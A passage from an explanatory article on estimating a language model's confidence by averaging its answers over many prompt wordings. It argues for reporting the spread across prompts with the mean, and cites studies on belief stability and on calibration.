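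Averaging over prompts can produce calibrated confidence that doesn't reflect a belief about any particular question. If a model's responses to different wordings are unrelated to the question, their mean will tend towards the same middling value for every question. That value can be calibrated in the same way as a constant prediction of the base rate.

Stability has the opposite limitation, because it only compares a model's responses with one another. A model with a firm misconception would do well on Smolin and Wilder's prediction test, paraphrase tests and most coherence tests. Combining prompts can make such errors more stable. For example, averaging over option orders left models consistently wrong on more questions. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tries to get closer to real knowledge by checking whether a model also answers questions about neighbouring facts correctly. This test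 is stronger, but it relies on known answers to the neighbouring questions.

### Why to report the spread with the mean

The spread across prompts shows how much the mean depends on the choice of prompts, whether or not the mean describes a belief. Suppose two users each draw five prompts at random from the same large collection. If the probabilities in the collection have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between the users' means has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(2/5), or about 0.16. One user could easily report 0.62 and the other 0.78. If the standard deviation in the collection were 0.05, the typical difference would be only about 0.03. A reader given only a mean of 0.70 can't tell which case applies.

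The standard deviation is more useful here than a ratio such as Cox and colleagues' prompt-sensitivity ratio, because it is on the same scale as the mean.

The mean also doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a belief. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to read probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models. They measured how often a claim stayed above the threshold for belief when they combined it with other claims that the model didn't reject. For example, a model might find "Oslo is in Norway" as probable as "Paris is in France", but its belief about Oslo would be more fragile if it also found it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden.

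The probability of a claim explained less than half of the variation in this kind of stability. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable claims shifted more on average under repeated challenges from a user than more stable claims with similar probabilities. Dies and colleagues didn't measure stability across paraphrases, so a spread over prompts can't replace their measure, but their result shows that equal probabilities can reflect different beliefs.

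People seem to recognise this about themselves. In an experiment by Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026), participants estimated a probability from a series of clues. Before receiving another clue, 68% preferred to look at the old clues again rather than rely on their estimate. The preference was stronger among participants who were less confident in their estimate. A user of a prompt ensemble can easily keep the equivalent of the clues by saving the probability from each prompt.

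The spread only reflects differences between the prompts that the user included. In the mushroom example, a user who ran only the three "edible" prompts would see a reassuring standard deviation of 0.04 and would not learn that the "safe to eat" prompts average 0.50. The standard deviation across all six prompts is 0.16. The most informative report would list the prompts and give the mean for each style, here 0.80 and 0.50, along with the overall mean of 0.65.
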